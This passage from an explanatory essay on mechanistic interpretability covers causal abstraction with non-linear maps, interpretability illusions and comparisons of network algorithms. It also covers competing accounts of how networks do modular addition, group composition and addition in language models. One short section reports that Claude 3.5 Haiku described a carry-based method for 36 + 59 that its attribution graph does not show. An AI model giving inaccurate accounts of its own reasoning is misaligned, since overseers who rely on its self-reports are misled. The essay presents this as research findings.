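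Suppose the algorithm for the two-pair task stores only whether the first pair matches. Suppose also that input 3 is a matching pair followed by a mismatching one, and that input 7 starts with a mismatching pair. Copying the first number from run 7 into run 3 gives the code (7, 3), which no input produces. Under the algorithm, both pairs now count as mismatches, so the answer should be yes. The inverse map has to turn (7, 3) into some state of the layer, and the map's designer can choose an unused state that makes the later layers output yes.

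The designer never runs out of unused states. If a state makes the network score one answer clearly above the others, every state close enough to it does the same, because small changes to a state have small effects on the output. Even a tiny region of such states contains more points than there are codes, because the codes can be listed and the points cannot. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

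The construction doesn't depend on how the network gets its answers. The designer works out the algorithm's predictions in advance and builds them into the map, making it a giant lookup table. This resembles Putnam's rock, where the computation comes entirely from the observer's labels. But Chalmers's repair, which requires a system to respond correctly to changes and to have a separate part for each variable, doesn't exclude this case, because the mapped network responds correctly to every permitted swap and each variable has its own value.

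### What trained maps can do

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing power. The identity map leaves the units as they are, and with it they searched for the best groups of units. The orthogonal map is essentially the rotation from distributed alignment search. The most flexible map is a reversible network, which is a neural network that can also run backwards. In the usual design, each step uses half of the values to compute an amount and adds it to the other half. For example, a step that adds the square of the second value to the first turns 3 and 2 into 7 and 2. The 2 is unchanged, so subtracting its square from 7 recovers the 3. Adding layers or widening them makes the map more powerful.

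They first repeated the two-pair experiments on a small network with 16 units in each of its three layers. With the orthogonal map, the scores for the verdicts on the pairs fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original experiments. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. The evidence that the third layer no longer represents the verdicts separately therefore depends on restricting the map to rotations.

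When the network had random weights and couldn't do the task, the most powerful map still achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The test inputs were new, so the map can't simply have memorised the training examples. More likely, the map itself had learned to compare the objects.

No map worked well for one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object. Accuracy was around 50% even with the reversible network, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues traced this to the map's limited capacity. Its accuracy on its training examples was over 99% when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million.

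The object's identity was probably still in the layer, because no two of the 1.28 million inputs checked had the same state. But the network had squeezed some states together. The closest two inputs with the same verdicts were about 0.085 apart, and the closest two with different verdicts were 0.16 apart. In the third layer, these distances were 0.0003 and 0.015. By Kirsh's and Clark's standards, the identity was present but hardly explicit.

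The most worrying result comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use a known algorithm. Each input has three pairs, and the correct answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers yes if either check passes. The other checks whether the first or last pair matches, then answers yes if the middle pair matches too. The two algorithms are equivalent for the same reason that 2x + 2 equals 2(x + 1). The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm in its second layer and another to use the second algorithm, then tested both algorithms on each network.

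| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | Identity and orthogonal maps | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "ands", then "or" | The same one | Perfect or nearly so | Perfect or nearly so |
| Two "ands", then "or" | The other one | About 0.75 | Perfect or nearly so |
| "Or", then "and" | The same one | Perfect or nearly so | Perfect or nearly so |
| "Or", then "and" | The other one | About 0.65 | Perfect or nearly so |

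The simpler maps pick out the right algorithm, and the reversible network can't tell the two apart.

### Language models that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from different stages of training. The task was again indirect object identification, but their algorithm was much simpler than the circuit in GPT-2 small. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second of the two names, and it outputs the other name.

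Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a reversible network as the map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of all four sizes. It also matched the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, though less well than before training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the states of these small models become crowded into a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

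The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network used as the map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training progressed. The orthogonal map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The researchers repeated the comparison on five other training runs of this model, and most gave the same result. One run never learned the task, and in another they found no good map.

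The theorem assumes a network that solves the task because causal abstraction also covers runs without a swap. In such a run, the map turns a state into its code and straight back into the same state, so the network has to get the answer right by itself. The experiments succeed without such a network because they measure interchange intervention accuracy only on runs with a swap. A swap usually creates a new code, like (7, 3), which the map can send to whatever state gives the desired answer. An untrained model can therefore score 100% even though, by the strict definition, it doesn't implement the algorithm.

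An easy check is therefore to compare the score with the network's accuracy without interventions. If the score is higher, the map is probably doing part of the task. Even the orthogonal map sometimes failed this check, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned some of the task too.

### How powerful should the map be?

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any variable that the network encodes non-linearly. If they allow non-linear maps, they can find such variables but will also find algorithms that the network doesn't run. There is no agreed rule for how much complexity a given gain in accuracy can justify.

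Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful probe may learn to compute a value that the network never computes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise, for example by training the same probe on random labels and distrusting it if it learns those equally well. Other researchers proposed reporting accuracy at several levels of probe complexity, or measuring how briefly one can describe the labels with the probe's help. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled.

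The theorem shows that interventions offer less protection against this problem than they seem to. A flexible map can set the network's state as well as read it, so it can compute the right answer and then set a state that makes the network output that answer.

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues give a common reason for this: later stages of a system can easily read information that a weighted sum can extract. They also report that, as of 2025, nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. They mention a possible exception in a smaller model trained on games of Othello. Li and colleagues (2023) reported that this model used a non-linear code for the board, but Geiger and colleagues point to later work that questions the finding. In neuroscience, some researchers think even linear maps are too permissive,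 while others think they are too restrictive.

Sutter and colleagues are tempted to favour linear maps, because the linear scores followed the model's performance during training, but they say they can't justify this formally. For explicit algorithms, Kirsh's and Clark's tests offer a justification. If the next step must be able to use a value easily, the map shouldn't need to do much more work than that step does. An eight-layer map may extract a value that no later part of the network could extract in one step. This rule wouldn't always require a linear map. If a recurrent network unpacks an onion code by removing one item at a time, a map that does the same is a fair test, but the researcher would first need evidence of how the network decodes it.

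Another response is to use untrained networks as controls. If a map scores 100% on both the trained and untrained versions of a model, its score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The eight-layer map fails this test on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and the orthogonal map passes it. But when two algorithms both fit the trained network, an untrained control can't show which one the network uses. The networks with a built-in algorithm are a better control for that, because they show whether a map also scores well for an algorithm that the network doesn't use.

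A stricter test requires the map to work on unfamiliar inputs. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, the reversible network still scored perfectly and the orthogonal map did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had probably learned something about particular names, whereas the trained model seems to treat different names similarly.

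It matters how the new inputs differ from the old ones. In the two-pair task, every test example contained new random vectors, and the map still scored over 80% on an untrained network. Comparing two vectors is a general rule that a map can learn by itself. Success on new inputs is therefore more convincing if the map couldn't have learned the rule by itself.

Geiger and colleagues can accept the theorem because they separate implementation from explanation, and look to generalisation and prediction for explanation. On this view, even if a strange map establishes implementation in a minimal sense, we can still ask what anyone can learn from it. We would learn nothing from the map in the proof, because its designer has to know the network's state and the algorithm's answer for every input before building it. The drawback is that we then learn very little from the claim that "the network implements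 this algorithm" until someone adds which map they used and what it predicted.

### Several circuits, several algorithms

Limiting the map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) enumerated the candidate explanations of small networks and found that they were not unique. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary of the results, several algorithms can fit the same network, and one algorithm can fit different subspaces of it.

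A network with four hidden units is enough to show how this happens. It has two inputs, p and q, and should output yes if exactly one is on. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(p − q), h₂ = ReLU(q − p), h₃ = ReLU(p + q − 1) and h₄ = ReLU(p + q). The output is h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ + h₄, and a value above 0.5 counts as yes.

| p | q | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
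| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | no |

If we set h₃ and h₄ to zero, the other two units still get every answer right, by checking for "p without q" and "q without p". If we instead set h₁ and h₂ to zero, h₃ and h₄ also get every answer right, by counting the active inputs and subtracting 2 if both are on. Of the 16 possible sets of hidden units, six give the right answer on all four inputs.

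A single circuit can also fit more than one algorithm. Since h₁ and h₂ are never active together, the step that combines them could be either "or" or "exactly one of these". Copying h₁ from the run with p = 1 and q = 0 into the run with p = 0 and q = 1 makes both units active. The network still outputs yes, which fits "or" and rules out "exactly one of these".

Swapping values in the full network reveals more than removing units. Suppose someone claims that h₁ and h₂ are the whole mechanism. Replacing h₁ with 0 in the run with p = 1 and q = 0 should then change the answer to no, but h₄ keeps it at yes. The network runs both procedures and adds the results, so the two circuits are not really competing explanations, and each is incomplete. Non-uniqueness is a more serious problem when two algorithms make incompatible claims about the same state and every available test fits both.

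### Changing the answer through a dormant path

Even a linear map can find a direction that changes the output for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2024) calls this an interpretability illusion. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the paper, changing a subspace can alter a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the feature the researcher had in mind.

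Suppose a network is meant to output its input, x. Its hidden units are a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and its output is c + 2b. Unit a has no effect on the output. Unit b could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is 0 for every input. Only c contributes to the output.

We can now describe a and b by their sum and difference, which is a rotation and a change of scale. The sum and difference are both 3 when x = 3, and both 7 when x = 7. If we copy only the sum from the x = 7 run into the x = 3 run, we need a + b = 7 and a − b = 3, so a becomes 5 and b becomes 2. The output is then 3 + 2 × 2 = 7, the same as if we had replaced x. A search for directions would give the sum a perfect score, although the network doesn't normally use it.

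We can expose the problem in this example by copying both a and b from the second run. They become 7 and 0, and the output stays at 3. Copying more of the relevant information has less effect, which is a sign that the successful swap relied on an unusual combination of values.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method rather than from a fundamental flaw in it. They also argued that whether something is an illusion depends on the definition of causality, a point that Jørgensen and colleagues (2025) made too. In the example, the sum of a and b is a cause of the output if a cause is anything we can change to control the result, but not if a cause has to contribute to the result in ordinary runs. The second definition seems more relevant to which algorithm a network runs, because no input ever activates b. But we can't reject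 every swap that creates an unusual state, since swaps in distributed codes often create one. It is more practical to check whether the swap works through a part of the network that varies in normal use.

### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

If many circuits fit one algorithm and many algorithms fit one circuit, comparing two circuits may not show whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, therefore compare families of networks. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets researchers test whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying it.

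Their procedure, called Congruity, works like this for two models, M and N:

1. Find the parts of each model that don't matter for the task, and change them to create variants that should still run the same algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation turns the internal states of one model into those of another, and the reverse.
3. Check whether M is closer to its own variant than to N, and whether N is closer to its own variant than to M.
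4. Repeat with new variants n times, and count the number of times, s, that a model was at least as close to its own variant. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Each round has two comparisons. If the models share an algorithm, a model's own variant should be closer in about half of the comparisons, so over 100 rounds s would be about 100 and the score about 1. If a model's own variant is closer in 190 of the 200 comparisons, the score is 1 − |1.9 − 1| = 0.1.

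Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand as transformers. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and two count to detect duplicates. They made 100 variants of each algorithm, with different architectures and weights. Variants of the same algorithm got high scores. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

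They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in the GPT-2 models and a different one throughout the Pythia family. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The largest Pythia model, with 2.8 billion parameters, appeared equivalent to the one with 160 million. If that is right, researchers could study the smaller model and apply the result to the larger one. Some pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

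The results for the hand-written algorithms are more convincing, because models from one family have more in common than their algorithm. Their shared general design and training data could also make their internal states similar. The procedure also requires researchers to know which parts of a model don't matter for the task, so they still have to find the model's circuit.

The choice of maps still matters. Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between two interpretations is at most κ₁ + κ₂ + d + e, where d is the difference between the two models' internal states and e collects several error terms. Each κ is the greatest distance between two networks that implement the same interpretation. More permissive maps let more networks count as implementations, which makes κ larger. If every map is allowed, κ can be so large that even a very small d doesn't show that the two interpretations are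 close.

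## Rival accounts of how networks do arithmetic

Researchers have disagreed about how networks do arithmetic, even when the networks have a single layer and never make a mistake. If the tests described so far can settle which steps a network carries out, they should be able to do so for arithmetic, because it is one of the few tasks for which researchers can write down the candidate algorithms exactly and check a network on every possible input.

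Much of this research uses modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. For a modulus p, the inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The transformer had four attention heads and a 512-unit MLP. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no sign that 5 comes after 4.

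Let A be the angle 360° × ka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and define B and C in the same way for b and for a possible answer c. According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network does the following:

1. It looks up cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B in its embedding.
2. It combines them into cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.
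4. It adds up these scores for several frequencies.

Suppose p is 5 and the network has to add 3 and 4. With k = 1, each number is 72° further round the circle than the one before, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. Step 2 gives a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59. This is the point at 144°, which represents 2, the right answer.

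| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

A perfectly precise network would need only one frequency. But when p is 113, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 on any single frequency, so a little noise could put it ahead of the right one. Additional frequencies help because each gives high scores to different wrong answers. The network used five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

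Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies in the weights. The embedding had sizeable components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the MLP to the output could be reduced to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the MLP's activations were close to a multiple of cos(A + B) or sin(A + B), which accounted for 93% to 98% of their variation. The output layer reads these values with a single weighted sum, so they are explicit by Kirsh's and Clark's standards.

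The ablations also had the predicted effects. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores clearly increased the loss, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations halved the loss, and removing only those directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

The training curves also fit this account. The network soon got its training pairs right but didn't generalise to new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. After only about 1,400 passes, removing five frequencies began to do more and more damage to its performance on the training pairs. If the network had relied on memorised answers until it generalised, the removal should have made little difference, because a memorised table would be spread over all the frequencies.

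This is strong evidence for the values in step 2, but weaker evidence for how the network computes them. Formulas with products of sines and cosines fitted 433 of the 512 MLP units well, and replacing those units' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%. However, a formula for a unit's output doesn't determine how the network computes that output.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this procedure the clock and describe another that starts from the same circle. The second procedure, the pizza, takes the midpoint between the points for a and b instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

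cos((A − B)/2) × (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2)).

It therefore lies on a line through the centre whose direction is half of A + B. With p = 5, three pairs of numbers add up to 2:

| Pair | Midpoint | Distance from the centre | Direction | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (0.31, 0.95) | 1 | 72° | 144° |
| 3 and 4 | (−0.25, −0.77) | 0.81 | 252° | 504°, the same as 144° |
| 0 and 2 | (0.10, 0.29) | 0.31 | 72° | 144° |

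All three midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, although one is on the opposite side from the other two. Each possible answer has its own line, so finding the answer is like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint.

The network still has to double the direction's angle, but it can do this approximately with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In one version, a midpoint (x, y) becomes the new point (|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2). For 3 and 4, this gives (−0.52, 0.35), which points at 146°, close enough to 144° to identify the answer. Unlike the clock, this procedure doesn't need to multiply a value from a by a value from b.

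The pizza algorithm is weak when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to tell. The algorithm's score for an answer c is |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C), which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to compare two transformers trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention, which can multiply, and one with constant attention, which can't. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the output scores respond to small changes in the embeddings of the two inputs, a and b, and is 1 if they respond identically. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the right answer's score depends mostly on the difference between a and b, and close to 1 if it hardly depends on it.

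| Measurement | Expected for a clock | Expected for a pizza | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Well below 1 | Close to 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

They also cut each network's embedding down to one circle at a time. The accuracy of the network with constant attention dropped to zero when a and b were certain distances apart, as the pizza account predicts. The other network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. For each circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula explained about 75%. These results distinguish the two accounts better than the ablations of key frequencies, which both accounts would have predicted.

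The distance factor is also evidence against Nanda and colleagues' network using a pure pizza algorithm. If its MLP had produced the values of an ideal pizza algorithm, cos(A + B) alone would have explained about 81% (8/π²) of the variation in those values, but it explained 93% to 98%.

When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the attention from constant to ordinary, the measurements switched from pizza to clock, with some networks in between. Wider networks needed more attention to switch. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but in these experiments, among transformers that got every validation example right, 34% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which neither account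 covers.

### One procedure after all?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. They examined two trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each kind. On the clock account, attention adds the angles, so all pairs with the same answer should reach the MLP as the same point on a circle. But in both networks, the inputs to the MLP units for a given frequency filled a disc, and two directions explained more than 99% of their variation. The midpoints of pairs of points on a circle also fill a disc, so even the supposed clock network seems to start by adding the two points.

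Their explanation is that each MLP unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b:

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + ψ)

The shifts φ and ψ vary from unit to unit. If they are equal within each unit, the units together carry only the sum of the two points, which gives the disc. If they are independent, the units carry both points separately, which gives a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface, that takes up four dimensions. Under these assumptions, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the clock's circle can't occur at this stage. The ReLU comes next and is nonlinear, so it can create the missing products from the sums.

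They then retested Zhong and colleagues' two measurements, including on a network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side. This network had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, the supposed signs of a clock, even though it had no attention with which to multiply. The measurements therefore seem to detect whether φ and ψ match rather than whether the network multiplies before the MLP.

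It would still be too strong to say that ordinary and constant attention lead to identical procedures. The two types of network differed significantly in every comparison, and the difference in gradient symmetricity was very strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some units in networks with ordinary attention received inputs that already contained a term depending on A + B. They describe attention as a weak non-linearity, which suggests that it does a little of the clock's multiplication and the MLP does the rest.

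Three parts of the original claim remain: the network turns numbers into angles, reaches values close to cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) after the MLP, and compares them with each possible answer. The account of how the network gets from the angles to those values has changed, and the first evidence hardly tested that step.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) unify the accounts at a more abstract level in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us replace some sums with several smaller ones. For example, we can find 7 + 12 modulo 15 from the remainders of 19 after division by 3 and by 5. These remainders are 1 and 4, and the only number below 15 with both of them is 4, so the answer is 4.

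A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, so the network can't use the theorem exactly. McCracken and colleagues propose that each unit instead picks out an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for its frequency. For example, with a modulus of 7 and a frequency of 3, the order around the circle is 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. A unit whose wave peaks at 0 is positive for 0 and its neighbours, 2 and 5. Units with other frequencies pick out other sets, and the right answer is the only number that belongs to all of them.

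This account makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if m frequencies are chosen at random, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 and six for a modulus of 1,130. The number should therefore grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern closely.

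The prediction supports the general scheme but doesn't distinguish between the clock and pizza accounts, since both fit it. McCracken and colleagues compare the two to programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. This is a reasonable use of the word "algorithm", but it makes the claim to have found a universal algorithm less specific about intermediate values than the claims it replaces.

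### Combining shuffles

Modular addition is one case of a more general task, combining two elements of a group. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as rotations or ways of rearranging cards. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on this task for various groups. Their main example is the group of 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement with the same effect as doing one after the other.

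One proposal is that the network has a matrix for each shuffle, multiplies the matrices for the two shuffles being combined, and compares the product with every possible answer. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation of the group, a different sense of the word from the one used for states with content. The rotations in the clock are also a representation in this mathematical sense, so the clock is a special case of this procedure.

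The comparison uses the trace of a matrix, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. Suppose someone carries out the combined shuffle and then undoes a possible answer. For one of the two representations that the main network used, the trace is the number of cards that end up where they started, minus one. The right answer leaves all five cards in place and gives a trace of 4, while an answer that is wrong by one swap of two cards leaves three in place and gives a trace of 2.

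These two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. Keeping only the part of the scores they explained reduced the loss by 70%, and removing the rest made no difference. Chughtai and colleagues also extracted the product matrix from the hidden layer. Networks trained from other random starting weights used the same general method with different representations.

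Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and architecture and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each hidden unit tests whether the combined shuffle belongs to a particular block, for example the 24 shuffles that move the first card to third place. If it does, the unit's two inputs cancel and the unit stays at zero. If it doesn't, the unit can become active and favour the shuffles outside the block. The intermediate values would then represent where individual cards go, not the entries of a product matrix.

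In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed. The circuit they describe is easiest to follow with three cards. In this example, the three places have the values 1, 2 and 4. The first shuffle swaps the cards in places 1 and 2, and the second swaps those in places 2 and 3. Together, they move the card in place 1 to place 3, the card in place 2 to place 1, and the card in place 3 to place 2.

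There is one hidden unit for each combination of a starting place and a final place. Take the unit for a move from place 1 to place 2. The first shuffle sends a card from place 1 to place 2, which has the value 2. The second shuffle fills place 2 from place 3, which has the value 4. The unit computes ReLU(4 − 2) = 2. For a move that really happens, both values belong to the same place, so the unit's activation is 0. These are the activations of all nine units:

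| Starting place | Final place 1 | Final place 2 | Final place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit lowers the score of every answer that includes its move. The right answer loses 0 + 0 + 0. The answer that leaves all the cards in place loses 0 + 3 + 0, and the other four wrong answers lose between 1 and 3. The right answer gets the highest score, although the network has only compared places.

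The weights in this circuit have both properties that the earlier researchers noticed. They are combinations of matrix entries from one representation, and they are the same for all shuffles in a block. Wu and colleagues prove that input weights with both properties must have this form. The nine activations serve the same purpose as a product matrix but aren't equal to it, and several are 0 for moves that don't happen. As with the clock, researchers had taken a description of the network's results as a description of how it computes them.

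### Testing an explanation by proof

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by trying to turn each into a proof of how accurate a network is. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of it. If an explanation is right, it should allow a shorter calculation. Their method has four parts:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
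2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised version.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get these right.

They applied it to 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards. The account based on blocks guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any network. They couldn't obtain a useful guarantee from the representation account either, because it doesn't explain how the ReLU units multiply matrices. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, and the average guarantee over all 100 was 50.4%. Its proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to check every input.

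In 45 of the networks, they found visible departures from their own circuit. Some lacked units for certain moves, and others used different place values for different units. The method is good at exposing gaps in an explanation because a vague or incomplete one can't produce a strong guarantee. But a guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an account. Wu and colleagues had to choose how to turn the informal account of blocks into a calculation, and they admit their choices may have been too pessimistic.

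They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the block-based account couldn't be true, and the results went in the same direction as before. The interventions' success was therefore only weak support for the account, though their failure could have counted against it.

Wu and colleagues' circuit also explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one representation of five-card shuffles much more often than another that uses matrices of the same size. In the circuit, the common one needs at least 25 hidden units and the rare one at least 100. Neither earlier account had suggested this difference.

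*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the approach to multiplication modulo n, where some numbers have no inverse. Modulo 6, for example, no number times 2 gives 1. But 2 and 4 form a small group of their own, in which 4 behaves like 1, because 2 × 4 = 2 and 4 × 4 = 4. The paper reports that a transformer's computation appears to divide into such groups, with the familiar waves inside each one. This account explains a substantial fraction of the transformer's output scores for the moduli the paper selected.

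Researchers still can't predict which representations a given network will learn. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this among the field's open problems and notes that the representations vary with the random starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the appearance of particular frequencies in two-layer networks to a lottery ticket mechanism, in which some parts of a network start with a lucky advantage. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines whether training leads to these representations for every finite group.

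### Addition in language models

A language model learns addition along with everything else in its training text, so it could easily end up with a less tidy method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes the model's method as a "bag of heuristics", in which many units each respond to a simple pattern and promote answers that fit it. The paper classifies one unit in layer 30, for example, as responding to results between 4 and 6 and to results with a certain pattern of digits. The ten number tokens this unit promotes most include 5, 05, 005 and 905. The other six, such as 948 and 891, don't obviously fit either description, so the labels capture only part of what the unit does.

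*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) instead argues that three language models use the clock algorithm. It proposes that they represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. Circles suit quantities that repeat, such as the last digit, and the line tracks size. In the model the paper describes in most detail, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b. Layers 19 to 27, with help from a few attention heads, then use that helix to produce the answer.

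To test this, the paper models the hidden state at the last token as a helix for a + b, using only nine parameters. At some layers, this model did better than a general-purpose summary of the same states by 27 principal components. This result is good evidence that the sum is present as an explicit intermediate value. The paper also takes it as compelling evidence for the clock algorithm, because it considers computing the helix for the sum to be the central step.

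The results from small networks make that conclusion less secure. A network that uses the pizza algorithm, or one that carries the two inputs separately into its MLP, can also end up with the sum on a circle. Establishing that the model uses the clock algorithm would require showing how layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices, for example by testing whether the strength of the result depends on the distance between a and b.

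The two accounts of language models are also less opposed than their titles suggest. A unit that reads a circle on which numbers repeat every ten steps could respond only to sums ending in 5, and someone examining that unit alone would classify it as a heuristic. The example in layer 30 responds to properties of the result, so earlier layers may already have computed the sum by some other method. Moving the state from the position for 95 to the position for 96 would distinguish the accounts. The whole answer should change to 96 if a single value for the sum drives it, but if separate units respond directly to patterns in the inputs, they should continue to favour 95.

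The best-known example of arithmetic in a language model is Anthropic's 2025 attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph shows two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum's approximate size and one that computes its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Both paths can be simple. Once the last digit is 5, the candidates are 85, 95, 105 and so on, so any estimate between 90 and 100 is enough to pick out 95.

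When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. This method gives the same answer, but it requires passing the carried 1 from the ones to the tens, and the graph doesn't show that intermediate value. The model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of its method. The graph has limits too, since it describes a single prompt and holds the attention patterns fixed.

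To test the two accounts directly, a researcher could replace the state that holds the result for the last digits with the corresponding state from 32 + 53. Both sums end in 5, but 2 + 3 produces no carry. If the model carries, its answer should change from 95 to 85, because it would add only 3 and 5 for the tens. If it combines a last digit with a separate estimate of the size, the answer should stay at 95. The result would apply only to the model tested, and a newer one may well add differently.

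## Generalization and learning speed as further tests

An account of how a language model gets from 36 + 59 to 95 should also predict what the model does with other sums. If it works only for the sums researchers used to find it, it may be just a compact record of them. An algorithm could therefore also count as more than a fit if it correctly predicts what the network does with inputs that researchers didn't use to find the algorithm. A related proposal is to examine what the network learns quickly when its training continues.

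### New inputs and native vehicles

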